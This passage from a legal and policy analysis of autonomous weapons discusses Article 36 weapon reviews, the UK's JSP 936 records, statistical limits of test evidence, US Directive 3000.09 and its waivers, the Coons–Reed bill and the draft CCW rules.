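Even the better missions carry some risk of hitting a lorry. With one false match expected among 100 lorries, the chance of hitting at least one is about 63 percent, and stricter matching in the forest lowers it to about 10 percent. The ICRC's test sets no probability below which the user should no longer expect a mistake. The commander may also have to do more than set limits. If the link works and no launcher is about to fire, an officer could check the six or seven images the software has matched. Under Sari's condition, Article 57 would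 then require that check if the officer could tell a launcher from a lorry more reliably than the software can.

All of these estimates depend on the software's recognition rates and on how many lorries will be on the road that day. Testing can supply the first but not the second. A commander who knows only that the software is "99 percent accurate" does not have enough information to decide.

### What a weapon's log can establish

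A log could help investigators check whether the weapon and its operator kept to the limits. It could record the search area, the time allowed, the version of the target profile and the required confidence. For each match, it could save the image or signal, the score, the location and the time. Investigators could then see whether the weapon left its area or fired below the required confidence, and whether a warning reached the operator in time to stop the strike.

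Recovering a weapon's targeting log may be difficult, because a munition that explodes on its target destroys anything stored on board. It would have to transmit the log before impact, and jamming could prevent that. Investigators would also need records of the matches the weapon rejected and the attacks it abandoned, because they could not tell from completed strikes alone how often it had correctly held fire.

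The log cannot prove what the object was. If the software misclassified a blurred image of pipes, an investigator may misread it too, so someone still has to examine the wreckage or find another source. A recorded score of 97 percent does not mean a 97 percent chance that the vehicle was a launcher, because the score may not account for how many lorries were nearby. People may also have been standing just outside the image.

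Investigators also cannot tell from the weapon's log whether the commander had good reason to launch. For that, they need the planning file, including the estimate of civilian traffic, the reasons for choosing the area and duration, and an explanation of why nobody could check the matches before the strikes. A weapon could attack ten lorries exactly as its operator set it to, and log every attack perfectly, even though the commander should never have launched it.

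## Legal review and testing of new weapons

A commander who sends autonomous weapons to hunt for rocket launchers needs to know how often their software mistakes a lorry for a launcher. That figure has to come from tests. Government lawyers should also have decided whether the weapon's use is lawful before the commander receives it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make that decision for every new weapon, and is one of the few rules in the law of war that apply in peacetime.

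### What Article 36 requires

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty does not define these terms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) takes a "means" to be equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, which excludes software that only helps a pilot navigate. A "method" is a general way of fighting, such as attacking with swarms of drones. On this reading, the Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? systems need a review because they help officers find targets, even though people make the final decision.

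The duty to review a weapon begins when a state starts to study it, although the review can be brief at that stage. A state that buys a weapon abroad must carry out its own review rather than rely on the word of the manufacturer or another government. Reviewers look first for a specific ban on the weapon and then apply the general rules, including any human rights and environmental law that binds the state. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, not by every possible misuse.

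Reviewers can approve a new weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions. For example, Buchan suggests that a reviewer should allow an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack only structures and vehicles with nobody in or near them.

Article 36 leaves the review procedure to each state. A standing committee or a single official with enough legal expertise can carry out the review, and the article does not require the state to publish the result. During the drafting, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea did not win wide support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*.

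More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The true number may be higher, since a government can review its weapons without announcing it. Britain and Australia have described their procedures in some detail, and Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland have explained what they think a review must cover. The United States and Israel are the only non-parties known to conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy. It reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a program like Maven, which serves many different weapons, might fall outside its definition.

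### British and Australian practice

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes how military lawyers at a defence research and doctrine centre carry out the British reviews. The centre is independent of the army, navy and air force chains of command. Its lawyers normally review a weapon when the ministry first commits money to developing a capability, again when it commits to buying particular equipment, and finally when the equipment enters service. They also review sights, data links and software that processes target data.

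If Britain were buying the weapon that hunts for launchers, the project team would have to give all relevant test results, including live firings and computer models, to the lead lawyer, who would list them in footnotes to the legal advice. The team would then check that the lawyer had understood the technology, and a second lawyer would review and sign the advice. For an urgent purchase, the lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up later. If they decide that equipment needs no review, they record that decision.

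The lawyers usually serve for three years, while a weapon may take much longer to develop, so the footnotes let a new lawyer see which tests support the earlier advice. The second lawyer may catch a legal mistake but will probably not notice a failed trial that the project team left out of the file.

The Australian Department of Defence requires staff to involve its lawyers at every formal decision point for a new or materially modified weapon, and to complete a legal review before the weapon enters service. For autonomous weapons, Australia's guide extends the review to the weapon's whole life. The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* divides such a review into three stages: lawyers advise the designers, determine whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in combat, and then monitor its use.

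### The records required by JSP 936

British reviewers can also draw on records that the military must keep about artificial intelligence. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers software for uses ranging from target recognition to personnel management. It requires project teams to seek legal advice at the start. The table shows how some of the required records apply to the launcher-hunting weapon.

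| Record required by JSP 936 | What a legal reviewer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The operating context | Whether the developers designed the software for towns or only for open country |
| The origin of the data | Where the training images came from, and whether they included lorries carrying pipes |
| Separate data for training, testing and verification | Whether the final test used images the software had not already learned from |
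| Known errors and weaknesses | Which vehicles the software tends to confuse |
| The division of tasks between people and software | Who remains in control of an attack |

The senior boards of the main defence organisations must also send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the ministry's second most senior civil servant. The directive singles out AI used to apply force for special attention. Projects with the most serious ethical risks need approval from the same official or, in exceptional cases, from ministers.

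Some important provisions of the directive are only recommendations. Teams "must" test the software throughout its operating context, including difficult cases, but "should" provide evidence that their tests covered enough of it. A cover note describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. In 2026 a report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, listed by PulseAugur, examined the practical difficulties of applying the directive.

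JSP 936 requires a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, but sets no maximum error rate. Where software replaces people, teams must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. A reviewer comparing the weapon with human crews would therefore need to know how often crews mistake lorries for launchers.

### Tests as legal evidence

The reviewer of an autonomous weapon must ask whether it can distinguish lawful targets well enough in the place where commanders expect to use it, and test results are evidence on that legal question. With a rifle, the reviewer can largely leave the question of distinction to the soldier who fires it, because the soldier chooses the target.

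Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests, it reliably tells combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist for deploying it only in suitable conditions. The checklist works only if it reaches the people using the vehicle. Participants in a 2023 expert meeting cited by Buchan wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions a reviewer had assumed and any limits the reviewer had set.

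Buchan worries about neural networks because developers cannot always explain how they behave, and a good test record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". JSP 936, by contrast, accepts that individual outputs may be impossible to explain and relies on testing to establish the overall risk.

Testing can be enough when the battlefield closely resembles the test conditions, but an explanation of how the software identifies targets becomes more valuable when it does not. If engineers know that the software recognises launchers mainly by their long tubes, the reviewer can predict that it will confuse them with pipes, even if no test included pipes. If developers cannot show that a system is predictable and secure, Buchan recommends that reviewers consider limiting it to defence, to stable surroundings or to use under direct human control, and reject it if no such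 limit is adequate.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose engineers show the software *n* civilian lorries and it never mistakes one for a launcher. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

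The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The engineers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to support a claim that the software makes fewer than one mistake per 1,000 lorries.

| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the error rate | Expected mistakes among 1,000 lorries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10 |
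| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 0.1 |

The software's true error rate may be much lower than the bound, but a small number of trials cannot show that. If the software makes one mistake, the engineers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim of one in 1,000. They would also need separate evidence for buses, ambulances and other vehicles, and demonstrating the same rate for each of five types would take 15,000 trials in total without a mistake.

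Few programmes could afford thousands of live firings, so engineers would have to test most of the recognition software on recorded or simulated images. These trials are often less independent than they look. If 3,000 images show only 30 lorries, each photographed 100 times from nearly the same angle, the evidence may be closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the upper bound rises to about 10 percent. JSP 936 warns that software may respond to different features of simulated images than a person would, so an image that looks realistic to an engineer may still be a poor test.

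The trials must also represent the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Suppose all 3,000 took place in open country and included no lorries carrying pipes, and the commander sends the weapon to a district where one lorry in ten carries them. If the software mistakes half of those for launchers, it will misidentify 5 percent of all lorries there, fifty times the upper bound from the trials, which was valid only for the kinds of vehicle tested.

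An enemy can make this problem worse by searching for the software's mistakes. The formula applies only if engineers draw their trials at random from the conditions the weapon will meet. An enemy who discovers that a certain paint pattern fools the software can put it on hundreds of vehicles, so an error that almost never occurred in testing may occur every day. Buchan describes how someone could alter a school bus so that a targeting system mistakes it for a military transport. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime because of hacking, false signals, enemy countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with other systems.

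Testers can imitate some of these attacks, and JSP 936 requires teams to analyse how an adversary might induce a wrong output. A team learns something useful when it tries to deceive the software and fails, but it learns little about how the software would respond to attacks that nobody on the team thought of.

### Changes that require another review

A weapon's software may change many times after the original review. Buchan argues that a modified weapon counts as "new" under Article 36 only if the change is material. A state would not need another review after making a drone lighter to save fuel, but it would need one after altering software that defends its own network so that the software can attack the enemy's network. The British rule seems broader because it requires a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability.

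These tests are harder to apply to software that learns from data. For example, engineers might retrain the launcher-hunting software on new images to improve its performance in snow. The change might appear immaterial because the weapon's function would stay the same, but the software could become worse at recognising lorries in the desert. JSP 936 therefore requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update.

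Clean trials of the old version do not automatically count towards the new one. If the ministry updated the software every month and wanted fresh evidence for an error rate of one in 1,000 each time, it would need 36,000 clean trials a year. It could reuse stored images, but if developers keep adjusting the software until it passes a test on those images, the result no longer shows how well the software handles unfamiliar vehicles.

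Learning during a mission is a greater problem, because the weapon may no longer behave as it did when engineers tested it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, conclude that systems able to alter their own program in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that militaries need before fielding a weapon. A military could instead collect data during missions, retrain the software at base, and release the new version only after testing it.

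Buchan disagrees with the Australian view that review should continue throughout an autonomous weapon's life. His reading of the word "new" is persuasive, but Australia's approach is safer for weapons whose behaviour depends on data. Lawyers would not have to repeat the whole review after every minor update. Engineers could rerun the tests each time and notify the lawyers if the results fell outside the limits in the original advice. A new type of target, a different sensor or a lower confidence requirement should always lead to another review.

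A move to a very different environment should also trigger a new review, even if nobody has changed the software. In 2003, Patriot batteries operated among many friendly aircraft using criteria suited to heavy missile attacks. JSP 936 requires forces to monitor whether a system is still operating in the conditions it was designed for, and to take it out of use if its behaviour goes beyond acceptable bounds. In Buchan's view, a state must also review its weapons again when its legal obligations change.

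### Whether national reviews are enough

Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that a state has no better way to avoid using unlawful weapons than to review new ones. There is a good argument for this, since Article 36 already covers new technology without a new treaty, and lawyers who join a project early can have a design changed before the state has spent much money on it. States also have a reason to take reviews seriously, because unlawful weapons can expose them and their soldiers to legal responsibility.

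The main objection to legal review is that states judge their own weapons, usually in secret. Buchan reports doubts about whether some states conduct reviews rigorously, or at all. Even an honest reviewer depends on evidence from the people who want to buy the weapon. *Supporting Resources*, a guide for British defence project teams, notes that the second part of JSP 936, which includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public.

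Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew that a weapon failed in heavy rain could exploit this. But a government could safely publish how many weapons it had reviewed, how many it had rejected or restricted, and what statistical evidence it normally expects. Outsiders could then judge whether the reviews ever affect a decision.

States have taken some steps towards common methods. In 2020, France proposed that they exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together, and in 2022 six states, including Australia, Britain and the United States, proposed a list of good practices. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) summarises a meeting in Sydney of experts from eight states. NATO has also been developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

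More recent work focuses more on expertise and purchasing. Buchan wants states to spend more on technical help for reviewers and to turn the reviewers' findings into practical guidance for commanders. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) covers purchasing, which matters to reviewers because a contract can determine what evidence they see. If the supplier does not have to hand over its data and the results of failed tests, the reviewer may have only a summary of the successful tests.

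As a modest next step, states could adopt a shared format for reporting test results, covering the number of trials and failures, the software version, and where and under what conditions the trials took place. Each state would still reach its own legal conclusion, as Article 36 requires. But if a report listed 3,000 trials without a failure, all in open country in daylight, an ally would know that it had to run its own tests before using the weapon in a town at night.

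## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

In the United States, a weapon that selects its own targets may need senior officials' approval as well as a legal review. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding, when forces receive them for operational use. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012. The U.S. Department of Defense's current text, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), is the fullest public example of how a military approves such weapons.

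The 2023 revision changed little. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, written for the department, Garamone (2023) described the directive's core as unchanged. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office that receives requests for approval, called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive sets requirements that a weapon has to meet but, he added, does not prohibit any particular weapon.

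### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so it would cover the launcher-hunting weapon from the earlier example if the US Army developed it as a small armed drone. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Decision-support software such as Maven therefore appears to fall outside the directive, however many targets the software proposes.

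The Army next has to work out whether the weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of six launchers counts as such a group, but a model of launcher does not. If the operator tells the weapon to find any launcher of a certain model, the weapon selects the target and is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model, the area and the time.

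The category can also depend on tactics. A missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses it so that only the chosen targets are likely to be in view when its seeker switches on. If the crew fired the same missile towards a road they had never observed, they would leave much of the target selection to the missile. Under the directive, commanders must get senior approval before they use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption.

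Some autonomous weapons are exempt too. The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage only equipment, not people. The table applies these rules to variants of the Army's weapon.

| Variant of the weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks six launchers that an operator has already located | Semi-autonomous | No |
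| Searches a district for any launcher | Autonomous | Yes |
| Makes the same search while an operator watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Defends a staffed base against incoming rockets under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous, local defence | No |
| Defends the same base against attacking soldiers under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
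| Carries no warhead and only sends back images | Outside the directive | No |

Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the exemption for local defence. The exemption makes sense where a crew has only seconds to stop a missile, but the 2003 shootdowns show that a defensive weapon can endanger anyone flying nearby. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and a legal review, and their design must allow for human judgment.

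The department's purchasing rules must also require project teams to document why a weapon is exempt. This short document may matter as much as the review, because the senior officials would not review a weapon wrongly classified as exempt.

### Approval before development

The launcher-hunting weapon needs the review, so before formal development the Army must get approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Any one of them can block the project. A working group that includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and Joint Staff officers advises them.

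The three officials have to verify seven things:

- The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.
- The weapon will finish its attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator for further instructions.
- Its design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.
- Its safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity features minimise the probability and consequences of failures.
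- The Army has plans for realistic tests, including tests of what an enemy might do.
- The Army has plans to keep any AI consistent with the department's ethical principles.
- Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

For example, the Army could show that the operator must draw the search area on a map and set a time limit, and that the drone disarms itself and lands when the time runs out. Its test plan could include lorries carrying pipes and an enemy that puts out decoys. Most of the evidence at this stage is designs and plans, so the officials mainly judge whether the Army has anticipated the right problems. They can still demand a data link or a better camera without making the Army rebuild a finished weapon.

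### Approval before fielding

After the Army has built and tested the weapon, it seeks a second approval. For this approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, while the other two officials remain the same.

By this stage, the weapon's reliability must have been tested under realistic conditions, and the Army must have demonstrated that its training, controls and procedures let operators use the weapon lawfully. Operators must be able to understand the weapon's status and know how to activate and deactivate it. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Army also needs a final legal review and a system for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

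The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence", and its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains none itself. In the earlier example, 49 percent of the weapon's strikes in the district hit launchers, compared with 88 percent in the forest. The directive does not require the Army to report these figures separately, though a careful official would ask for both, and it does not indicate whether 88 percent would be enough.

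An "acceptable" level of failure is also a looser standard than doing everything feasible to verify a target. An official might accept a 2 percent error rate because the weapon is useful, even though an officer could prevent most of those errors by looking at the images before each strike. The directive allows for the stricter standard by requiring everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to follow the law of war, so a later attack could be unlawful even if senior officials had approved the weapon.

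Approval applies to the weapon and its intended use, not to individual missions. The Army would need a new senior review, at both stages, if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures changed so substantially that the first approval no longer covered them. Moving the weapon from open country to towns would probably require a new review. A monthly software update might not, although the Army would still have to test it. The Army would normally be the first to judge whether a change was substantial, and it would have an interest in deciding that it was not.

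### The waiver for urgent military need

Suppose enemy rockets start hitting a city every night after the Army has finished its tests but before the second review is complete. Any official involved in the reviews can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the senior review because of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that term or limit how long a waiver can last.

The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the conditions attached to them. The directive requires testing and legal review in separate provisions that the waiver clause does not mention, so the Army should still have test results and a lawyer's opinion. But it would lose the examination by officials who did not build the weapon and may be more willing to ask whether the tests resemble the city where the weapon will be used.

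Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. The requirement is in section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the topics that an annual report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons must cover.

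A weapon could therefore be in combat for a month before the committees hear of the waiver, and the section gives them no power to cancel it. But an official who knows that he must explain his decision to Congress may be less willing to sign a weak request. The duty to notify Congress applies only to waivers, so Congress would receive no notice under this section if the Army classified its weapon as exempt or a revised directive exempted the whole category.

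### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. Many people have misread the requirement as a promise that a person will approve every attack. American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

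According to a 2018 government paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level of judgment depends on the context and can differ between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. An officer who studies the traffic in the forest, limits the search to one hour and launches the weapon may have exercised appropriate judgment without seeing any of the vehicles it attacks.

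The Patriot cases somewhat support this flexibility, because people required to approve every strike might approve many of them without much judgment.

The drawback is that the directive sets no minimum level of human involvement. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the launcher-hunting weapon needs a data link, because the directive defines weapons that an operator can stop but does not require that ability. It gives firmer instructions on training and controls than on the decision to attack.

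### What is known of its use

In 2019, seven years after Carter issued the directive, the department stated that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The armed forces may not have tried to build a weapon that required review, the exemptions may have covered everything they did build, or the prospect of a review may have discouraged project teams from trying. The statement does not show which explanation is correct or how well the officials would examine a difficult case.

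Officials became less open after that. SOFREP, a military news site, reports that Pentagon representatives at a later briefing declined to say whether anyone had used the process. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. The annual report to Congress, which an earlier defence act requires until the end of 2029, should give the defence committees more information than the public has.

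A Government Accountability Office audit published in October 2026 provides some evidence about related safeguards. The office surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division that helps to teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

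Ten projects are too few to represent 300, some were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. Most of the teams had taken at least the first steps towards following the principles. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, which could be a sign of careful work. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because the directive requires a monitoring system before officials approve fielding an autonomous weapon. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that the principles come from a memo, not a formal department instruction.

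### Objections and the officials' defence

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems they raise. A critic can also object that the waiver removes the senior review when commanders are under the most pressure to use a new weapon and most likely to overlook its faults. If the department does not disclose its approvals, refusals and waivers, outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever blocked a weapon.

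Officials defend the directive as a set of requirements on top of ordinary testing, purchasing rules and legal review. The American government has also argued, in another 2018 paper, that automated target identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. On that view, delay harms civilians as well as soldiers. If the Army's weapon makes fewer mistakes than the artillery it would replace, each month of review could lead to deaths that the weapon would have prevented.

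This is a fair defence of having a waiver, but a weaker defence of one with no time limit and no requirement to finish the review afterwards. The department could, for instance, allow a weapon into combat for 90 days and withdraw it unless the three officials had approved it by then. It could also safely publish how many weapons officials had approved or rejected, as governments could for their legal reviews.

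### New doctrine and a new directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, quotes a new chapter on the future that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in contrast to current systems, in which a person initiates the action. The doctrine adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also includes new material on reducing civilian harm and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for ethical guidelines but leaves others to write them.

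The Army would still have to take its launcher hunter through the directive's review process, because doctrine does not approve weapons. But doctrine does influence what the armed forces ask industry to build. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That goes further than the directive, which would allow the Army's weapon to choose and strike a vehicle that no person had seen. The official's assurance is about practice, which the department could change without breaking any rule in the directive.

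On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum calling on the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that it also requires an updated directive on autonomous weapons that accounts for AI's rapidly changing abilities. The memorandum directs the Pentagon to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This wording adds little on target verification, because a weapon could respect the chain of command and operational authorities and still mistake lorries for launchers.

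The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until early September. In late September the new directive was still not public, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* described the revision as still under way, but both newspapers were relaying the same Washington Post report. It is unconfirmed whether the department had issued a new version by December. If it completed one without publishing it, Congress should still find out, because a fiscal year 2024 law requires the defense secretary to report and explain any change to the directive within 30 days.

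Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. Small changes to the definitions could have large effects. If the new version treated "all launchers in this district" as a specific target group, the Army's weapon would be reclassified as semi-autonomous and no longer need senior approval, even though the weapon itself had not changed.

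### The Coons–Reed bill

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed putting the review process into law. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), copies much of the directive but changes who decides and what they can waive.

| | Directive of 2023 | Coons–Reed bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Three senior officials | Under secretary for research and engineering |
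| Approval before fielding | Three senior officials | The same under secretary, after consulting the vice chairman |
| How long an approval lasts | No fixed limit | Three years |
| What officials can waive | The senior review | The updated legal review before fielding |
| Software that is not a weapon | Not covered | Covers "artificial intelligence capabilities", with an unclear exception |

The bill's main advantage is that the department could not rewrite it. The three-year limit would also force officials to re-examine a weapon whose software and surroundings had changed gradually. But the bill would leave both approvals to the official who oversees the department's research and remove the under secretary for policy from the process. It would also allow the under secretary to waive the updated legal review during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The text permits a waiver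 "for longer than one year", which may be a drafting error for "no longer than".

Another exception covers any weapon that nobody monitors continuously, if the defense secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days. Unlike section 1061, this waiting period would let Congress intervene before a weapon reaches combat. But exempt weapons would not have to meet the bill's testing requirements, whereas the directive requires testing even for weapons that need no senior review.

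The bill sorts weapons into two levels as a way to define appropriate human judgment. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. The launcher hunter would be in Level 2. The levels measure danger, but the bill does not specify what a person must do differently at each.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the proposal into its draft of the annual defence authorization act. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft also requires human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would create a collection of reports on failures and near misses, which could reveal that several units had met the same fault. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work as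 expected, although the administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The committee's bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its own version that month, which Liang describes as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. In mid-November committee staff were still negotiating a compromise, and it was unclear whether the Coons–Reed provisions would survive. Both bills expire if Congress does not pass a final version by 3 January 2027. Reed is in line to become the committee's chairman after the Democrats' victory in the November elections, which would put him in a strong position to try again.

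### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that authorisation may be hard to get. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

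Officials want the new command to have "service-like authorities", some of the powers by which the Army or Navy develops and buys equipment. The directive applies to every part of the department, including the new command, but it assigns the duties to test weapons, arrange legal reviews and submit weapons for approval to the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command. If the new command develops its own weapons, the revised directive should explicitly give it the same duties. Otherwise its staff could argue over whether the command or one of the services had to submit the launcher hunter for review.

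### Whether a supplier can rely on the directive

Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon also have reason to ask how firm the directive is. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons and in the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth rejected those limits and sought to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries, while Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude. Anthropic sued. By October it had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

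The directive could not have given Anthropic the first of these assurances even if the department had promised never to change it. It permits fully autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. It is also an instruction from the department to its own staff, so the department can revise it, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, without a supplier's consent. If the department revised the directive, a contract that allows "any lawful use" would allow whatever the new version permits, unless a statute or treaty forbids it.

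A supplier could try to copy the directive's 2023 requirements into its contract, so that a later revision would not change what the department had agreed to. This would preserve the testing requirements, but also the vague term "appropriate". The supplier would still have to detect a breach, which may be impossible if the military uses the model on classified missions.

The department reasonably argues that officials answerable to the public should decide how the armed forces fight, and that commanders cannot depend on software whose maker might withdraw it during a war. This is a strong objection to letting a company veto individual missions, but it is less persuasive against a limit both sides accept before signing, because the department can refuse the terms and buy from someone else. A company that wants an assurance to outlast a change of policy needs a specific promise in its contract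 or a rule in a statute. The Coons–Reed bill would forbid lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", but the department would still decide what level is appropriate.

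## The draft international rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but could not change a treaty alone. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that states agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That 1980 treaty bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, so rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafts the rules. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block what all the others want. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and dealt mainly with administrative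 and procedural decisions.

In 2023 the parties asked the group of experts to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced successive versions of a "rolling text", including those of 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026. The group adopted its final elements during the night of 4 September 2026.

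### Duties and recommendations in the drafts

The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) uses "prohibited", "shall" and "must" for duties and "should" for recommendations. Even the duties would not bind states until they are put in a treaty, except where they repeat existing law.

| Type of rule | Main provisions in December 2025 | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with the law of war | "prohibited" |
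| Prohibition | Using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | "prohibited" |
| Prohibition | Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | "shall refrain" |
| Process | Human judgement and control suited to the context | "is needed" |
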